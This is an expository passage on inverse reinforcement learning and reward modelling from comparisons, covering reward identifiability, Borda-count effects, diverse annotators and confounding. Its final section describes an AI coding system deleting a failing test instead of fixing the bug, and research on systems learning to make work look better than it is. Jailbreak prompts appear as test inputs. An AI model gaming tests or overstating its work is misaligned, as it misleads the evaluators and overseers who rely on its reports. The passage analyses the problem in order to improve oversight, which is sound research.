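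Computer scientists reached the same equations in a different way. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a sequence of actions, such as a driver's turns on the way to work. The maximum-entropy version, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues developed from 2008, finds the most random behaviour that matches the driver's averages for features such as distance and time on motorways. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that, with matching units, this model and the economists' model give every sequence of actions the same probability. They differ only in interpretation. Economists suppose that the driver has reasons the analyst can't see, whereas in the maximum-entropy model she acts as if she valued randomness itself.

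The method works at very large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences fitted to 110 million trips on Google Maps. The model's recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero fits any behaviour, because every course of action is optimal for someone to whom nothing she does makes a difference. In the logit version, a zero reward no longer fits every behaviour, because someone with a zero reward and the same number of actions in every state would take them all equally often. But many other rewards still fit the observed choices equally well.

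Suppose a walker can stay at home, with a reward of 0, or climb a hill and look at the view. She might dislike the climb and love the view, or enjoy the climb and not care about the view. If the climb and the view are together worth 3 in both cases, then, ignoring discounting, she climbs on 95 per cent of days in both.

| | Reward for climbing | Reward for the view | Climbs now | Climbs if the path no longer reaches the view |
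|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loves the view | −2 | 5 | 95% | 12% |
| Enjoys climbing | 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |

The general rule is that one can pick any number h for each state, pay it to the person when she arrives and take it back when she leaves:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × (expected h of the next state) − h(s)

The added rewards cancel along every path, so r′ and r lead to the same behaviour. In the example, h is 5 at the top of the hill and zero elsewhere. If actions start leading to different states, the added rewards may no longer cancel in the same way, and r′ and r can lead to different predictions.

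Economists usually choose among these rewards by assuming they know the reward of one action in each state. For example, Rawat and Rust mention a 2026 study of serialised-fiction readers in which Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. A wrong assumption doesn't worsen the fit to observed behaviour. An analyst who assumed that the view was worth nothing would describe the walker's past behaviour perfectly but make badly wrong predictions about the diverted path.

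A change in the environment can settle the question. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that observing a person in two environments with sufficiently different consequences identifies her rewards up to a constant. Even without such a change, some predictions are the same under both accounts. For example, if the walker had to pay a fee worth 1 unit to climb, she would climb on 88 per cent of days under both accounts.

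All this assumes that each further step of delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion. People's behaviour often fits hyperbolic discounting better, in which a day's delay lowers the value of a reward due today much more than that of a reward due in a year. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that under such discounting, behaviour generally doesn't provide enough information about the reward to identify the best course of action.

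### Goals or mistakes?

A woman smokes every day and says she wants to stop. Her behaviour fits a person who likes smoking and is wrong about herself, and it fits a person who would rather not smoke and fails to resist. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this ambiguity into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which stands for everything, biases included, that turns what she wants into what she does. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Every reward is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because some planner connects the two. Three extreme pairs fit anyone:

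- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and does it.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst action.

Watching her in more environments doesn't help, although it did for the walker, because each of these accounts can explain whatever she does next. If an AI system is supposed to serve her, then whatever it does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits her behaviour.

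When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that this doesn't help either. The extreme pairs need only a few more lines of code than a description of the behaviour, and no pair can be much shorter than that description. A realistic pair is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes. Every pair also has a twin of almost the same length in which both the reward and the planner are reversed.

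The theorem is sound, and it extends the point in section 2 that we can infer nothing about preferences from choices without an assumption about noise. The claim about simplicity is less secure. A realistic account of a person is complicated, but the shortest program for her behaviour might be too, and it might itself model her goals and mistakes. The reversed twin is harder to dismiss, because its program differs in length from the original by only a few characters, and that is a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants to smoke.

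Another response is that fairly modest assumptions about people may be enough. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) assumes that people plan, but may have false beliefs and discount hyperbolically, and then infers their preferences, beliefs and biases together from how they move around a simple grid. Suppose someone sets out for a salad bar by a route that passes a doughnut shop, and stops there instead. Her route makes no sense if she wanted doughnuts all along and knew of a nearer doughnut shop, but it does if she planned to eat salad and gave in to temptation on the way.

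*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that people's systematic errors can reveal more about their rewards than perfect rationality would, provided that the model describes the errors correctly. Inference with the logit model also relies on mistakes, since it estimates the size of a utility gap from how often people take the worse option.

Armstrong and Mindermann would accept such models, since they say that inferring rewards requires "normative assumptions" that observation can't supply. The disagreement is about how many assumptions are needed. In a narrow setting, a few may be enough. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, and so could infer what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve. A whole human life has no such obvious goal, and nobody has shown that a short list of biases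 would cover one.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Most RLHF data come from many people, and the Bradley-Terry model assumes they all have the same utilities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed what happens when this assumption fails. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, including who the person is, what instructions she had and her mood.

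Suppose 55 per cent of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. The developer has unlimited comparisons, spread equally over the three pairs.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 1.52 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | 0 |

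A beats both rivals by majority, but the reward model ranks B first and predicts that A would win only 37 per cent of comparisons with B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This happens because maximum likelihood adjusts the rewards until each response's predicted average win rate matches the observed one. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so a response that wins more often on average must receive a higher reward.

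B may still be the right answer, because 45 per cent of people like A least. If they prefer B to A by 2 units of utility and the majority prefers A to B by 1, B has the higher average utility. If the strengths are swapped, A does. Both cases produce the same comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. The Borda count does give that order when hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response.

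One problem with the rule is that the winner can depend on a response that nobody would use. Without C, A would come first. Another is that people can gain by lying. If A's supporters falsely ranked C second and B last, B's average win rate would fall to 0.45 and A would win.

In 2023 the same authors tested the effect on a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had published in 2022. People had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, and a reward model trained on all of them had no information about which standard applied. The test used "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

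| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the researchers trained a model to estimate a range of rewards for each response, then used a value near the bottom of that range as its score. A response that is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other has a wide range, so its score is low.

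### Annotators who differ

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that, under simplifying assumptions, a pooled reward model estimates a weighted average of people's utilities. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over their comparisons, where p is their probability of choosing the first response. Someone who is split 50–50 on every comparison gets a weight of 0.25, and someone who is split 90–10 gets 0.09, so the model gives less weight to people with strong preferences. The peanut soup example in section 4 showed the same effect.

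Their alternative drops the logit curve and selects the rewards that predict the winner in as many comparisons as possible. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always favours the response with the higher average utility, much as in Manski's median condition. To test the method, they gave a language model the survey answers of 200 real Americans and had it estimate, for 43,834 pairs of responses, how likely each person would be to prefer one response to the other. They then fitted utilities to each simulated person and treated the average utilities as the truth.

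With 200,000 sampled comparisons, the usual reward model's weights were 63 degrees from the true average, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. The new method reduced the angle to 41 degrees and lowered the share of pairs on which the model disagreed with the average person from about 12 per cent to 8. Sorting people into two latent classes also helped, but less, and three or five classes did worse than two.

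The gain is substantial, but the people were simulated, and averaging their utilities assumes that one unit means the same for each person. The method would also fail for the peanut soup, where the minority's strong dislike breaks the symmetry.

Recovering the separate groups is harder still. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two responses can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. For example, a population split equally between the rankings ABC and CBA produces a 50–50 split in every pair, and so does one split equally between BAC and CAB. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. As section 3 showed, a developer can also tell such populations apart by linking several choices by the same person, but this requires recording who made each comparison.

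### Confounded comparisons

Missing attributes are a problem for reward models too, because attributes of text tend to be correlated. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used a public dataset that scores each response for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated choices from a known reward that weighted truthfulness one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They then trained reward models on the texts and choices, without the scores, and varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in the training data. They tested the models on new responses with either the same correlation or a negative one.

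| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy with a negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only on similar data would see almost no difference between the four models. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third column is the realistic one. The correlation doesn't explain all of that column's 8-point drop, since accuracy fell by nearly 5 points even when the scores were uncorrelated in training. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that more data would eventually separate the two attributes, because they were never perfectly correlated.

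Their other experiment concerned people who judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. A doctor may ask technical questions and also like technical answers, so it is hard to learn from her choices whether jargon suits the question or the person. The researchers simulated users who cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness, and included each user's priority in the reward models' input. When each group judged only its own kind of prompt, the models predicted its judgments of responses to the other group's prompts with just under 55 per cent accuracy, when guessing would give 50. Accuracy improved as the groups shared more prompts, and improved further when the researchers trained the models not to use clues about which group a prompt came from. Assigning prompts to people at random would remove the confounding altogether.

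### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Suppose an AI system that writes software can either fix a bug or delete the test that reveals it. Evaluators see the same message, "all tests pass", in both cases, so they choose each option half of the time. If one evaluator in ten opens the code and always prefers the fix, evaluators choose the fix 55 per cent of the time. Its reward is then only 0.20 higher than the reward for deleting the test, a difference that a slightly nicer layout might also produce.

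*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studied this problem in theory and found that a system trained on such judgements may learn to make its work look better than it is, or may waste effort on showing off good work. Even a developer who knows exactly what the evaluators could see may be unable to recover the right reward. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes to model what evaluators believe happened and use this to interpret their choices. This should help when evaluators' beliefs differ between the two cases, but in the example their beliefs are the same.

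Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are about equally good from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. Both produce shares near 50 per cent, and the Bradley-Terry model treats both as small differences in reward. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice are

η + β × Δ

where Δ is the difference in reward that the evaluator would see after careful thought, β is the attention she gives to the comparison and η is a habit, such as favouring longer answers. If β is the same for all pairs and there are no habits, the rewards only change scale. If β varies, the ranking can change. Suppose that A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that the flaws of C are obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A. A then wins 60 per cent of comparisons with either rival, and B wins 88 per cent against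 C. Every majority is right, and everyone would agree on the ranking after careful thought. Yet B has the higher average win rate, 0.64 against 0.60, so the reward model puts it first.

Comparisons alone can't reveal which differences evaluators missed. Xing proves that any set of rewards fits the data, given suitable habits of attention. To look for signs of uneven attention, Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two chatbots. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the votes, the sum differed from zero by more than chance would explain, so no single set of rewards fits them under that model. But differences in taste could produce the same pattern, as in the example with 55 and 45 per cent, so the votes don't show that uneven attention was the cause.

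Collecting more votes is a poor way to make up for inattentive evaluators. When attention is low, the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two responses is better grows as 1/β². Halving the attention given to each comparison therefore quadruples the number needed, and if evaluators don't look at the code at all, no number of comparisons will show which response is better.
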